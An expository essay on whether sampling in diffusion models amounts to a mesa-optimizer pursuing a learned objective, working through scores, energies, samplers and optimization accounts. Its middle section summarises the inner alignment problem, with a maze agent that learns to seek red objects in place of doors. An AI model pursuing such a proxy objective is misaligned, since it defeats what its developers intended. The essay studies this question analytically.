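# Is iterative denoising in diffusion models the optimization of a learned objective?

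## What does a diffusion model do, and what is a mesa-optimizer?

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that produces new data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The data can be images, and *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) also lists video, proteins, molecules, physical fields and, increasingly, language. A mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research, is a trained model that itself searches for whatever scores well on some objective, which may differ from the one its makers trained it on.

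Each denoising step in a diffusion model follows an estimate of the gradient of the data's log-probability. Much of numerical optimization also works by following a gradient, so a diffusion model may be optimizing something it learned whenever it generates an image. Whether that would make it a mesa-optimizer depends on the details of how diffusion models work and what counts as a mesa-optimizer. The details about diffusion models are mostly elementary probability.

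### Training the denoiser

Suppose the data are photographs. Each photograph is a list of pixel values, and so a point x0 in a space with one dimension per value. Training spoils the photograph on purpose by adding Gaussian noise:

x = x0 + σε

Here ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and σ, the noise level, sets how much of it goes in. At a small σ the photograph looks grainy; at a large one nothing of it remains visible. The denoiser, a neural network, takes x and σ and returns D(x, σ), an estimate of x0. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower the denoising loss:

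loss = average of ‖D(x0 + σε, σ) − x0‖² over photographs, noise and noise levels

Practical versions weight some noise levels more than others, but the task is still ordinary regression. No part of the loss involves generating new pictures.

Even a perfect denoiser cannot recover x0 in general, because many clean photographs could have led to the same noisy photograph x. Let m be the posterior mean, which is the average of those clean photographs weighted by their probability given x. If the network returns a, its expected squared error is ‖a − m‖² plus the spread of the clean photographs around m. The spread does not depend on a, so a perfect denoiser returns m, and its loss is still not zero because the spread remains.

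For example, if a data set contains only the points −1 and +1, equally often, Bayes' rule gives the perfect denoiser as D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²). At x = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the output is 0.96, which is close to +1. At the same x with σ = 2, the output is 0.12, which is close to the data set's average of 0 and far from both points. The same happens with images. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, computed the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and found that its output approaches the mean image of the whole collection as the noise grows. An average of many pictures is blurry, so a single call to the denoiser does not make a good picture out of pure noise.

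### From the denoiser to the score

Let p(x; σ) be the density of noisy data at noise level σ. The score is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to x, and it points in the direction in which the density rises most steeply. Nobody can write down p for photographs. A perfect denoiser nevertheless supplies the score, by an identity that goes under the name of Tweedie's formula:

score = ∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

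The density of noisy data is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centered on each clean data point. At x, the gradient of each bump points toward its center x0 and equals the bump's height times (x0 − x)/σ². The gradient of the log density is the sum of these gradients divided by the total height. This is the average of (x0 − x)/σ² over the clean points, weighted by the heights of their bumps at x. These weights are the posterior probabilities of the clean points given x, so the average is (m − x)/σ², where m is the posterior mean. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the same derivation in two lines of calculus.

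In the two-point example, the score at x = 0.5 points toward +1 at low noise (about +1.86 when σ = 0.5) and back toward the middle at high noise (about −0.09 when σ = 2).

*When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) traces the identity to Robbins in 1956, Miyasawa in 1961 and Stein in 1981. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph by Lai, Song and colleagues, is the best source for the machine-learning history and the current theory. Hyvärinen showed in 2005 how to fit a score to data without knowing the density, but his method required derivatives that take a lot of computation. Vincent avoided them in 2011 by adding noise to the data, which turned the task into denoising. In 2019 Song and Ermon trained one network over many noise levels, and in 2020 Ho and colleagues arrived at nearly the same training by another route, with a network that predicts the noise ε rather than the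 clean image. The best estimate of the noise is −σ times the score, so predicting the noise amounts to predicting the score in different units. Flow models, a closely related family, predict a velocity. Dai and Du show that, at least for the usual Gaussian noising, this velocity is also the score after rescaling and a shift, so an argument about the score applies to all of these models.

### Three ways to take a step

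Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Generation is the work of the sampler, a short hand-written loop that calls the denoiser repeatedly. It starts from pure noise at a large σ and, in the usual design, goes down a preset list of noise levels to zero. Write s for the score that Tweedie's formula gives at the current x and σ, z for fresh standard Gaussian noise, σ′ for the next lower noise level, and v = σ² − σ′² for the variance that the step removes. Three update rules recur throughout the literature:

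| Rule | One step | Noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse SDE | x ← x + v·s + √v·z | falls from σ to σ′ |
| Probability flow ODE | x ← x + ½v·s | falls from σ to σ′ |
| Langevin dynamics | x ← x + η·s + √(2η)·z | stays at σ |

The reverse SDE (stochastic differential equation) is based on a theorem that Anderson published in 1982. Gradually adding noise to data is a random process, and Anderson proved that running it backward in time gives another random process of the same type, with an added push along the score. The reverse process therefore adds fresh noise at every step, even though its purpose is to remove noise. Without this fresh noise, the full push along the score would squeeze the points too tightly together, and the samples would vary less than the data.

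The probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation) adds no noise, so the random starting point determines the result. Its score term is half as large as the one in the reverse SDE. Lai and colleagues stress that deleting the SDE's noise term does not give the ODE, because the two agree only with this factor of ½. With an exact score and very small steps, points have the same distribution at every noise level under either equation, although their individual paths differ. Karras and colleagues prefer to write the ODE as dx/dσ = (x − D(x, σ))/σ. A step from σ to σ′ then moves x a fraction (σ − σ′)/σ of the way toward the current denoised estimate. A single step to zero noise would land on the posterior mean, which is blurry, but small steps let the estimate sharpen along the way.

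Unlike the other rules, Langevin dynamics keeps the noise level fixed. With a small step size η, it moves x around within one density, and in the long run x visits each region in proportion to its probability rather than settling at the mode, the point of highest density. Lai and colleagues describe how x takes very long to cross from one high-density region to another when the density between them is close to zero. In 2019, Song and Ermon addressed this by running Langevin dynamics first at high noise, where the regions merge, and then at lower and lower levels.

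When η = ½v, the reverse SDE step is exactly the sum of the ODE step's push and the Langevin step's push and noise. In the two-point example, at x = 0.5, with σ going from 0.5 to 0.4, v is 0.09. The ODE step leads to 0.584, the Langevin step to 0.584 + 0.3z, and the reverse SDE step to 0.667 + 0.3z. Half of the reverse SDE's push carries the points from the density at one noise level to the density at the next. The other half, together with the noise, only moves the points around without changing their density.

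Samplers differ greatly in how many times they call the denoiser. The model of Ho and colleagues typically needs 1,000 calls for each image, while Karras and colleagues needed only 35. *Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which solving the ODE instead of the SDE can reduce the number of steps from 1,000 to 10. The sampling loop is also separate from the network. Karras and colleagues treated the denoiser as a black box and applied new samplers to networks that other groups had already trained. For one network trained on ImageNet, the new sampler lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, from 2.07 to 1.55 without any change to the network's weights.

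### Energy

Physics supplies a second vocabulary for the same objects. An energy is a scalar function E, low where data are common and high where they are rare, that defines a density by

p(x; σ) = exp(−E(x; σ)) / Z(σ)

where Z(σ) is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Taking logarithms shows that E is −log p up to a constant. The constant vanishes on differentiation, so the score is −∇E, and moving along the score means moving downhill in energy. This is also why the score is so convenient: Z is an integral over the whole space, hopeless to compute for images, and the score does not involve it.

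A diffusion model has a separate energy for each noise level. Dai and Du describe it this way, with smooth energy landscapes at high noise and detailed ones near zero noise. For the two-point data set, the energy is x²/(2σ²) − log cosh(x/σ²), up to a constant. When σ is 1 or more, the energy has a single minimum at 0, where there are no data. When σ is below 1, it has two minima, which approach the data points at −1 and +1 as the noise fades.

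One can minimize an energy or sample from it. Gradient descent without noise ends at the bottom of whichever valley it started in. Langevin dynamics on the same energy returns samples from the whole distribution. With the two-point energy at σ = 0.5, descent from x = 0.5 ends very near +1 and stays there, while a long Langevin run spends half its time on each side. Both use the gradient at every step, but only descent is strictly a search for low energy. Much of the case for calling diffusion models optimizers depends on whether following the gradient of an energy counts as minimizing it. All of this also assumes a perfect denoiser. A trained network outputs a vector that need not be the gradient of any scalar function.

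### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally over a space of candidates, such as possible outputs, plans or policies, for those that do well by some objective "explicitly represented within the system". A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the optimizing, and the cap itself doesn't search over alternatives or contain an objective. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of a typical image classifier, which was optimized for accuracy during training but does not in general optimize anything itself.

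Training a diffusion model is optimization, because gradient descent searches for network weights that give a low denoising loss. Hubinger and colleagues call such a search process the base optimizer and its criterion, here the denoising loss, the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below" and treat as the opposite of "meta". The objective it uses to choose among its candidates is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the kind of algorithm the whole network carries out, not a second agent inside it.

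A mesa-optimizer's search must be learned, as chess programs illustrate. The strongest chess programs of 2019 combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics for judging positions, so training did not produce their search. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a plain network could play well only if it learned something like a tree search within its weights, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. A diffusion model also has a hand-written loop around a learned part, so the comparison bears on whether it fits the definition.

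Whether the search is learned matters because programmers specify only the base objective, and nobody writes down the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever network does well on the base objective. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training does not favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent may navigate expertly to a red chair, because its skill has carried over but the intended objective has not. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the more familiar task of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want. They also worry that a system may perform optimization nobody intended, which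 might push it to extreme actions far outside its purpose.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has a behavioral objective, even if it is only the trivial goal of doing whatever it does. A diffusion model's samples land where data are common, but this behavior does not by itself show that the model has an internal objective.

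Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is hard to check whether a given model is an optimizer, both because the term has no general and precise definition and because so little can be read from a network's weights. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define and described the paper's approach as "very mechanistic". He mentioned other approaches, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, where the test is whether treating a system as if it had goals helps to predict it. A diffusion model would probably qualify more easily under some of these looser approaches, but the mechanistic one gives "mesa-optimizer" its technical meaning.

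### Four candidates for "the objective"

When someone says that a diffusion model optimizes an objective, the word could refer to any of four things.

"Objective" could mean the training loss, which is a function of the network's weights. Gradient descent lowers this loss during training. Sampling changes the sample x but not the weights, so it cannot lower the training loss.

"Objective" could also mean the energy, a function of the data point and the noise level. The data and the noise determine this function completely, so nobody chooses it. It measures how improbable a point is, not how bad it is.

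By contrast, a person chooses an added reward for a purpose. It might be a classifier's confidence that the picture shows a dog, or a second network's prediction of how people would rate the picture. The reward can be added as an extra term in the sampler, which is called guidance, or used to train the denoiser further. For example, someone who wanted only +1 from the two-point model could reward large values of x. The energy of the data would still be symmetric, and the preference for +1 would come entirely from the reward.

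Any mesa-objective would be inside the denoiser. For the two-point data, a network could, within a single call, try several candidate answers, rate each by its expected squared error, and return the best. That network would be a mesa-optimizer, and expected squared error would be its mesa-objective. Another network could compute tanh(x/σ²) directly, without generating or rating candidates. If the first network's search is fine enough, the two networks would have the same training loss, imply the same energy, respond the same way to an added reward, and produce the same samples. Only examining their internal computation could show which one is the mesa-optimizer.

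## With a perfect score, does sampling descend an energy?

Dieleman's blog post *The paradox of diffusion distillation* likens sampling to training a network by gradient descent, except that sampling updates pixels instead of weights. It also points out that many fast samplers borrow techniques from optimization, such as reusing earlier directions, as momentum does. If sampling fully matched optimization, it would end at a point of low energy, as an optimizer does. Assuming a perfect score makes this easy to check, because it removes the trained network's errors and leaves only the update rules.

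### A different landscape at every noise level

At any one noise level, the probability flow ODE moves x straight downhill on the energy. The difficulty is that the landscape changes between one step and the next. Adding noise blurs the density, and the blurring obeys the heat equation, the law by which warmth spreads through a metal bar. Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, uses this to work out how the exact score changes with noise. In terms of the energy, taken here to be exactly −log p, and with τ = σ²/2, the law reads

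∂E/∂τ = ΔE − ‖∇E‖²

where ΔE is the sum of the second derivatives of E. It is positive at the bottom of a valley, so valleys fill in as the noise grows. The data fix the energy at zero noise, and this equation then fixes every other landscape.

When the data form two symmetric clusters, Sarkar finds a critical noise level at which a single valley splits in two, as it does at σ = 1 for the two-point data set. A point that starts at x = 0.5 and σ = 2 and follows the ODE first drifts inward, reaching 0.36 by σ = 1, because the only valley is at 0. After the valley splits, the point reverses direction and reaches 0.53 at σ = 0.5, 0.91 at σ = 0.1, and +1 at the end. It moves downhill on the current landscape throughout, but an optimizer working only on the final landscape would not have taken this path, because the point first moves away from +1.

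The landscapes can be treated together as a single function of x and σ. But σ follows a preset schedule regardless of the energy, so this function need not decrease during sampling. Whether it does has to be calculated, and in one case the full calculation fits on a page.

### Standard normal data

Suppose that each data point is one number, drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, or N(0, 1) for short. Noise at level σ adds σ² to the variance, so the noisy data follow N(0, 1 + σ²). Everything else comes from this:

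- energy: E(x; σ) = x² / (2(1 + σ²)), up to a constant
- score: −x / (1 + σ²)
- perfect denoiser: D(x, σ) = x / (1 + σ²)

Each landscape is a bowl with its minimum at 0, wide at high noise and narrow at low noise. This is close to the most favorable case for energy descent, since there is only one minimum and it never moves.

Suppose sampling starts at σ = 10 and x = 20.1. This is two standard deviations out, since the noisy data has a standard deviation of √101, or about 10.05. In the form that Karras and colleagues prefer, the probability flow ODE becomes dx/dσ = σx/(1 + σ²), and its solutions are multiples of √(1 + σ²). As σ falls to zero, x shrinks by a factor of 10.05 and ends at 2.0, which is again two standard deviations out. This start is at the 97.7th percentile of the noisy data and ends at the 97.7th percentile of the clean data, and every other start keeps its percentile too.

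Combining the landscapes into one function does not make the ODE a minimizer. The height of x above the bottom of the current bowl is x²/(2(1 + σ²)), which stays at 2.0 throughout sampling because the point moves inward as the bowl narrows. The full −log p, which includes the normalizing constant, does fall from 5.2 to 2.9, but the entire fall comes from that constant. It is the same for every starting point, including x = 0, which never moves.

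A plot of only the data energy, x²/2, would look more impressive, because this energy drops from 202 to 2. That drop is probably why sampling looks like optimization. But the starting noise determines the final energy, and a start three standard deviations out would end at 4.5.

Ordinary gradient descent on x²/2 ends at 0 from any start, so the score does not account for the difference between the two procedures. Without its fresh noise, the reverse SDE scales x in proportion to 1 + σ² and takes 20.1 down to 0.2. With the noise, the end point is random, with mean 0.2 and variance 0.99. These are exactly the mean and variance of the clean values that could have produced a noisy value of 20.1, so the reverse SDE draws one of those clean values. Under Langevin dynamics on the data energy, the dependence on the starting point fades. After a total step size of t, the mean is 20.1·e^(−t) and the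 variance is 1 − e^(−2t). By t = 5, the mean is 0.14 and the distribution is almost exactly N(0, 1).

| Procedure | Ends, from x = 20.1 | Ends, over all starts at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability flow ODE | 2.0 | N(0, 1) |
| Reverse SDE | N(0.2, 0.99) | N(0, 1) |
| Langevin dynamics on the data energy | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| Reverse SDE without its noise | 0.2 | normal, standard deviation 0.1 |
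| Gradient descent on the data energy | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent is the only procedure in the table that minimizes the data energy. The reverse SDE comes close when its noise is removed, but it is then no longer a correct sampler.

### The same example with 3,072 numbers

The gap between sampling and minimizing grows with dimension. In one dimension, the average of x²/2 over samples from N(0, 1) is 0.5, and many samples land near 0. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. If these numbers are independent draws from N(0, 1), the energy is half the sum of their squares, and a typical sample lies about 1,536 nats above the minimum (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). The standard deviation of the energy is only 39, so almost all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from the origin.

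The density at the origin is e^1536, or about 10^667, times the density in the shell. Samples still practically never land there, because the region near the origin has so little volume compared with the shell. The chance that a sample falls even halfway from the shell to the origin is below one in 10^424. A sampler with a perfect score reproduces this distribution. The ODE starts at a distance of about 557 from the origin and ends at about 55, with its energy as far above the minimum as when it began. Gradient descent would continue to the origin, where every value is 0, and return that same point every time.

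The minimum also depends on how the data are represented. Suppose we store each standard Gaussian value x as y = eˣ. The density of y peaks at y = e⁻¹, which corresponds to x = −1, whereas the density of x peaks at x = 0. Gradient descent on the energy of y would therefore settle on a different "most likely" point, although the data are the same. Sampling doesn't have this problem, because one can draw samples in either form and convert them to the other. Real images are not Gaussian, and finding out what their points of highest density look like requires experiments on trained models.

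### A mode-seeking algorithm, cut short

The similarity to mean shift is a better argument for the optimization reading than the general resemblance to gradient descent. Mean shift is an old algorithm for finding the modes of a smoothed data set. It repeatedly replaces x with an average of the data points, weighted by a bell curve around x whose width is called the bandwidth. With a Gaussian curve of bandwidth σ, this average is the output of the perfect denoiser for that data set. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that a straight-line step of the probability flow ODE lands between the current position and where a mean-shift step would land. The bandwidth shrinks along with the noise, as it does in one version of mean shift. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling Dynamics of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025) explains that the shrinking bandwidth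 was meant to help the algorithm escape minor peaks where it would otherwise get stuck.

So the sampler moves in exactly the direction that a recognized optimizer would choose, but not as far. In the N(0, 1) example, a full mean-shift step divides x by 1 + σ². Three full steps, at σ = 10, 5 and 2.5, take 20.1 to 0.2, then to 0.008, then to 0.001, which is effectively the mode. The sampler covers only a fraction (σ − σ′)/σ of the distance each time. With small steps, its total movement preserves rank and ends at 2.0. The step sizes therefore determine whether the procedure returns a sample or a mode, whereas in most optimization a poor choice of step size makes the answer late or inaccurate.

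For a finite training set, the distinction is harder to see because each training example is a separate mode at zero noise. With a perfect denoiser, the ODE ends at a training example, and therefore at a mode. But all the modes are equally good, and the starting noise determines which one the ODE reaches.

### Distance to the data

Permenter and Yuan (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, make the most careful case that sampling minimizes something. They drop probability altogether. Let K be the set on which the data lie, which for images they take to be a thin, low-dimensional surface in pixel space. Let dist(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of K, and let proj(x) be that nearest point. The function they consider is

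f(x) = ½ dist(x)²

Its gradient is x − proj(x), so a gradient descent step moves x straight toward the nearest clean image. Denoising does nearly the same thing. A noise vector in n dimensions has length about √n·σ, and if K has few dimensions, nearly all of that vector is perpendicular to K. Removing the noise therefore moves x approximately to the closest point on K.

Their assumption makes "nearly" precise. For constants η (at least 0 and below 1) and ν (at least 1), they require

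‖D(x, σ) − proj(x)‖ ≤ η·dist(x) whenever dist(x)/ν ≤ √n·σ ≤ ν·dist(x)

The denoised estimate may miss the nearest clean point by at most a fraction η of the distance to it, provided that the noise level matches that distance to within a factor of ν. The picture of dropping onto the surface supports this bound at low noise. The bound also holds at very high noise, because x is so far from all the data that any average of the data points is close to the nearest one relative to the distance from x. According to the paper, the highest noise level in most models corresponds to a distance of 50 to 100 times the diameter of the training set.

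The theorem concerns DDIM, a popular deterministic sampler. Each DDIM step is a straight-line ODE step that moves x a fraction r = (σ − σ′)/σ of the way to the denoiser's output. If the denoiser returned the nearest point exactly, the step would be x ← x − r∇f(x), which is gradient descent on f with step size r, and the distance to K would equal √n·σ throughout. Permenter and Yuan prove that if the denoiser has an error of η and the noise levels do not fall too fast, each step multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 − r(1 + η) and 1 − r(1 − η). For η = 0.1 and r = 0.12, each step brings x between 10.8% and 13.2% closer to the data.

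The authors tested the assumption on 10,000 sampling paths, using the CIFAR-10 training set as K and the perfect denoiser for that set. The error η stayed at or below 0.1, and ν = 2 was a safe bound. With these constants, the theorem does not guarantee that the distance reaches zero. As the number of steps grows, it allows σ to fall to 1/1,024 of its starting value and guarantees a distance of at most 1/512 of the original, so the authors finish with one full step to the denoised estimate. The account has also been useful in practice. Treating the denoiser's output as a noisy estimate of a gradient suggested a way to combine successive outputs. Together with a new list of noise levels, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10 from 16.86 to 3.79 at ten denoiser calls, with the same trained network.

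This also answers part of the objection about changing landscapes. Permenter and Yuan show that x − D(x, σ) is, for a perfect denoiser and a finite data set, the gradient of a smoothed version of f:

−σ² log Σ exp(−‖x − x0‖² / (2σ²)), summed over the data points x0

Up to a constant, this is σ² times the energy at noise level σ, and it approaches f as σ goes to zero. The distance account therefore rescales the same energies as before, replaces them all with f, and treats the difference between each rescaled energy and f as error. If that error is only a tenth of the gradient, "gradient descent on one fixed function" is a fair description of the path.

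But f is zero everywhere on K, so the theorem would also hold for a sampler that returned the same photograph every time. It doesn't determine which data point the sampler reaches, or how often. Suppose that the two-point data set contains −1 nine times as often as +1. This changes neither K nor f. From σ = 10, gradient descent on f sends every positive start, about 47% of all starts, to +1. The ODE with the correct score sends only the top tenth there, those above about x = 12. A start at x = 5 therefore goes to +1 under gradient descent and to −1 under the ODE. Both methods reduce the distance to zero, but only the ODE reaches the two points in the same proportions as the data.

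The N(0, 1) example is more extreme. The data can fall anywhere on the line, so K is the entire line and f is zero at every point. This leaves nothing to descend, yet the ODE takes 20.1 to 2.0. The distance function describes the approach to the surface on which images lie. Describing movement along that surface, which determines whether the result is a common or rare kind of picture, requires the density.

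### Descent in the space of distributions

The other account keeps the density and changes what gets minimized. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1999), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, studied Langevin dynamics, in which random collisions jostle particles as they drift down a fixed energy E. Instead of following one particle, they followed the density ρ of a whole cloud of them and attached a number to it, the free energy:

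F(ρ) = ∫ E(x) ρ(x) dx + T ∫ ρ(x) log ρ(x) dx

The first integral is the average energy of the cloud. The second is minus its entropy, which measures how spread out the cloud is. The temperature T sets the strength of the jostling, and F is the average energy minus T times the entropy. At T = 1, the setting used in sampling, F equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ to the target density exp(−E)/Z. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they coincide.

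To speak of steepest descent, one also needs a notion of distance between clouds. Jordan and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, whose square is the smallest average squared distance that the particles must travel to turn one cloud into the other. Starting from a density ρ₀, they chose each new density to minimize

½ (Wasserstein distance to the previous density)² + h·F(new density)

and proved that, as the step h shrinks, the sequence converges to the density that Langevin dynamics produces. So Langevin dynamics is an optimization method, and its objective is F. Yao and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, give the rate: at temperature 1, the divergence falls at a speed equal to the average squared length of ∇ log(ρ/p), where p is the target. It keeps falling until ρ = p.

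The free energy F of the whole cloud of particles can fall while the energy E of each particle rises. If every particle in the N(0, 1) example starts at x = 0, where E = x²/2 is lowest, an optimizer of E has nothing left to do. Langevin dynamics instead spreads the particles out, which raises their average energy from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the free energy. With 3,072 numbers per particle, the average energy rises from 0 to 1,536.

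F also cannot grade a single output, because it applies to the whole distribution. A sample of 2.0 is no worse than a sample of 0 if both come from N(0, 1). Suppose we move every sample halfway toward 0. The average energy falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but the divergence from the data rises from 0 to 0.32 because values far from 0 have become too rare. An objective over single outputs, averaged over all samples, is lowest when every sample equals the best output. The entropy term in F prevents this. If T goes to zero, the entropy term and the noise vanish, leaving ordinary gradient descent on E. Hubinger and colleagues' worry about optimization that pushes toward extremes fits an objective over outputs much better than it fits F at T = 1, under which concentrating on extremes is an error.

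### Running the noising process backward

All of this requires one fixed landscape. Some models do learn one, but for an ordinary diffusion model the result of Jordan and colleagues applies more naturally to noising than to generation. Adding pure noise is the case E = 0, in which F reduces to minus the entropy, so noising raises the entropy as steeply as possible. Many models also shrink the data while adding noise. For these, Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, find that the steepest-descent velocity for the free energy with E = x²/2 is −x minus the score. They then reverse the flow to generate samples, which flips the sign of the whole functional, so sampling increases the free energy that noising decreased.

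Reversing the process takes some care. With pure noise, the density p changes with σ² at the rate ½Δp. Going backward, the rate is −½Δp, and a diffusion term with a minus sign sharpens small ripples instead of smoothing them. *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026), which applies diffusion models to simulations in particle physics, calls the resulting equation ill-posed and repairs it by adding and subtracting a term. In the present notation, Δp is the divergence of p times the score s, and so −½Δp permits two readings:

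- −½Δp = −∇·(p·½s), which describes points moving with velocity ½s and no noise
- −½Δp = −∇·(p·s) + ½Δp, which describes points moving with velocity s plus ordinary, well-behaved noise

These are the probability flow ODE and the reverse SDE, whose score terms differ by a factor of ½. Neither returns a particular noisy image to the image it came from. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) describes the aim as retracing the same sequence of distributions in the opposite order. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) points out that the ODE is not even a time reversal in Anderson's sense.

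Entropy falls during generation in the N(0, 1) example, from 3.73 nats at σ = 10 to 1.42 at σ = 0, but it is a poor candidate for the sampler's objective because the data distribution does not minimize it. If the same flow continued beyond σ = 0, the variance would shrink from 1 toward 0 and the entropy would fall without limit as every point converged on the mode. The sampler stops at the data distribution because its list of noise levels ends there.

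The other defect is that the entropy functional is the same for every data set. From an exact Gaussian with variance 101, steepest descent on entropy passes through narrower and narrower Gaussians, whatever the data. A sampler for the two-point data, started from the same Gaussian, ends at −1 and +1. It can reach these points because it uses the score of the noisy data, which contains everything the model has learned. Steepest descent would instead use the score of its own current cloud.

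*Implicit Diffusion* (Marion, Korba and colleagues, 2024) gives the better account. It says that Langevin sampling minimizes a divergence over distributions, but that for denoising diffusion "there exists no natural functional" that the sampling process minimizes. Yao and Zhang claim instead that each denoising step is one of Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto's minimizing steps, but their equations don't support this. The minimizing step they write down shrinks x and moves it against the score, while the denoising step enlarges x and moves it along the score. They concede that practical denoising doesn't solve the minimization exactly, but attribute this to evaluating the score at the old point instead of the new one. Making the steps smaller would not fix the opposite signs. In the N(0, 1) case, a step that lowers negative entropy spreads the points out, whereas denoising has to reduce their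 variance from 101 to 1.

### An objective for the whole run

Another candidate is harder to dismiss. *Wasserstein proximal operators describe score-based generative models and resolve memorization* (2024) describes an entire run of the sampler, rather than each step, as the solution to a minimization problem. The objective includes a cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the final samples, where p is the data density. This is the average data energy of those samples. Noise in the points' motion and a penalty for moving them keep the solution from collapsing.

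A standard argument from control theory shows how this works for the reverse SDE. Suppose a controller can choose any push u at each step, so that the update is x ← x + v·u + √v·z, where the noise z cannot be removed. Each push adds a penalty of ½v‖u‖², and the final point adds a penalty of −log p at zero noise. In the limit of small steps, the expected total penalty is smallest when u = s, the score, at every step. The smallest expected penalty over the remaining steps, starting from x at noise level σ, is the energy −log p(x; σ).

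For the start at x = 20.1 and σ = 10, that total is 5.2. About 3.8 of it comes from pushing, and 1.4 is the average penalty at the end. Harder pushing would bring the final points closer to 0 and reduce the penalty, but the extra effort would add more to the total than the smaller penalty would remove. If pushing added nothing to the total, the policy with the lowest total would hold every point at the mode.

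In this sense, the reverse SDE does optimize an objective that contains the data energy. This doesn't conflict with Marion and colleagues, who were looking for a functional that falls as sampling proceeds, whereas this objective assigns a cost to a complete policy. But the minimization is finished before sampling begins. Its solution is the score, which can be learned by regression on noisy data without posing the control problem. The sampling loop only applies the pushes given by that solution, without comparing alternatives or computing a cost.

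## Can an energy be recovered from a trained model?

Even a small error in a trained denoiser can produce a vector field that is not the gradient of any energy. The usual networks map an image to an image, and their architecture doesn't guarantee that the output vectors form such a gradient. When they don't, "the energy that the sampler descends" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to compute it.

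### Testing whether a field is a gradient

A hiker who walks in a closed loop finishes at the starting height, so the climbs and descents cancel. The same is true of any gradient field. For the score s,

∮ s · dx = 0 around every closed path

If every loop passes this test, an energy exists. We can set it to zero at one reference image and find its value at any other image by adding up −s along a path between them. If some loop fails, two paths to the same image give different values.

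Checking every loop is impossible, but an equivalent local test is whether the Jacobian J of the score is symmetric at every point. J is the table of derivatives J_ij = ∂s_i/∂x_j. For an image, J_ij measures how much the score at pixel i changes when pixel j gets brighter. If s = −∇E, then J_ij is minus the second derivative of E with respect to x_i and x_j. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so J_ij = J_ji. *On The Hidden Biases of Flow Matching Samplers* (2025) uses the converse, the Poincaré lemma, by which a smooth field on the whole space is a gradient if its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere.

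For a perfect denoiser, the symmetry also has a statistical explanation. The derivative of its output at pixel i with respect to input pixel j equals the covariance of clean pixels i and j, given the noisy image, divided by σ². Swapping i and j doesn't change the covariance, so it doesn't change the derivative.

Every smooth field in one dimension is the gradient of some function, but this can fail in two dimensions. For example, the vectors of the field (−x₂, x₁) circulate around the origin, and its integral around the unit circle is 2π. A function with this gradient would have to increase by 2π on each trip around the circle and still return to its starting value, so no such function exists. The Jacobian also shows this, because its off-diagonal entries are −1 and +1, and the Jacobian of a smooth gradient field must be symmetric.

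The Helmholtz decomposition separates the two kinds of behavior. It writes a field as

s = ∇Φ + r, with ∇·r = 0

where Φ is a scalar function and r is the rotational part. The condition ∇·r = 0 means that r has no sources or sinks, so it only circulates. For a perfect score, r is zero and Φ is minus the energy.

### Measurements on trained networks

Sarkar proves that the exact score remains a gradient at every noise level, so any rotation in a trained network's field must come from approximation error. Vuong and colleagues measured this rotation. They trained a small convolutional network (about 4 MB) on MNIST's handwritten digits with 1,000 noise levels, and the same kind of network on compressed 8×8 codes of the digits, a setup called latent diffusion.

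For the loop test, they built closed paths in three ways:

- A random walk starts at a noisy digit and returns to it. It can wander into regions that training never covered.
- A rotation pairs up the components of the noise and turns each pair through a full circle. Every image on this loop contains equally probable noise.
- A projected path joins several noisy copies of one digit with straight lines, then moves the points in between out to the thin shell where noisy copies normally lie.

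The loop integrals were nonzero in both pixel space and the compressed space. For the local test, Vuong and colleagues computed a 64×64 piece of the Jacobian from 64 randomly chosen components, using 256 samples at each noise level. This piece covers less than 1% of the full Jacobian for a 784-pixel image, but one asymmetric entry is enough to fail the test, and they found asymmetry in both models. They saw similar behavior in standard CIFAR-10 models, both pretrained and trained from scratch. They conclude that the networks do not learn the score function.

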